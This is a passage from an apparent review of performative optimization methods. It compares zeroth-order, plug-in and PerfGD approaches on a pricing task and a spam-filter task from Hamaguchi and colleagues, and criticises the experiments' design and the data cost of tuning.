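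The zeroth-order method and the less demanding version of Hamaguchi and colleagues' method did not differ significantly. This makes sense because knowing the family adds little when revenue is linear in sales, as it is here. The plug-in method did significantly worse even though demand was linear, perhaps because it had to estimate 110 coefficients from noisy sales.

The spam filter had nine weights and a constant, and only spammers reacted to it. This was the only problem where the version that needs fewer resources significantly beat every other approach. The plug-in method's model was wrong again, because it used a single normal distribution for data that came from two classes.

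The comparison is useful, but it favours active perturbation in two ways. Hamaguchi and colleagues chose the problems, and one is designed so that PerfGD gets no information. They also count data points rather than deployments, which helps methods that try many decisions.

The amount of data needed for tuning is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these methods. Hamaguchi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of step size, perturbation size and batch size for the zeroth-order method, running each three times with a third of the full data budget. The search therefore used up to 36 times as much data as one final run. Their more sample-efficient version has an additional setting with three options, which raises this to up to 108 times. This is easy in a simulation, but a shop can't run dozens of trials on its customers before it starts using the method.

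None of the tests in this section deployed a decision to real people. They therefore did not measure how smooth or noisy a real population's response is, which determines how large a perturbation should be.
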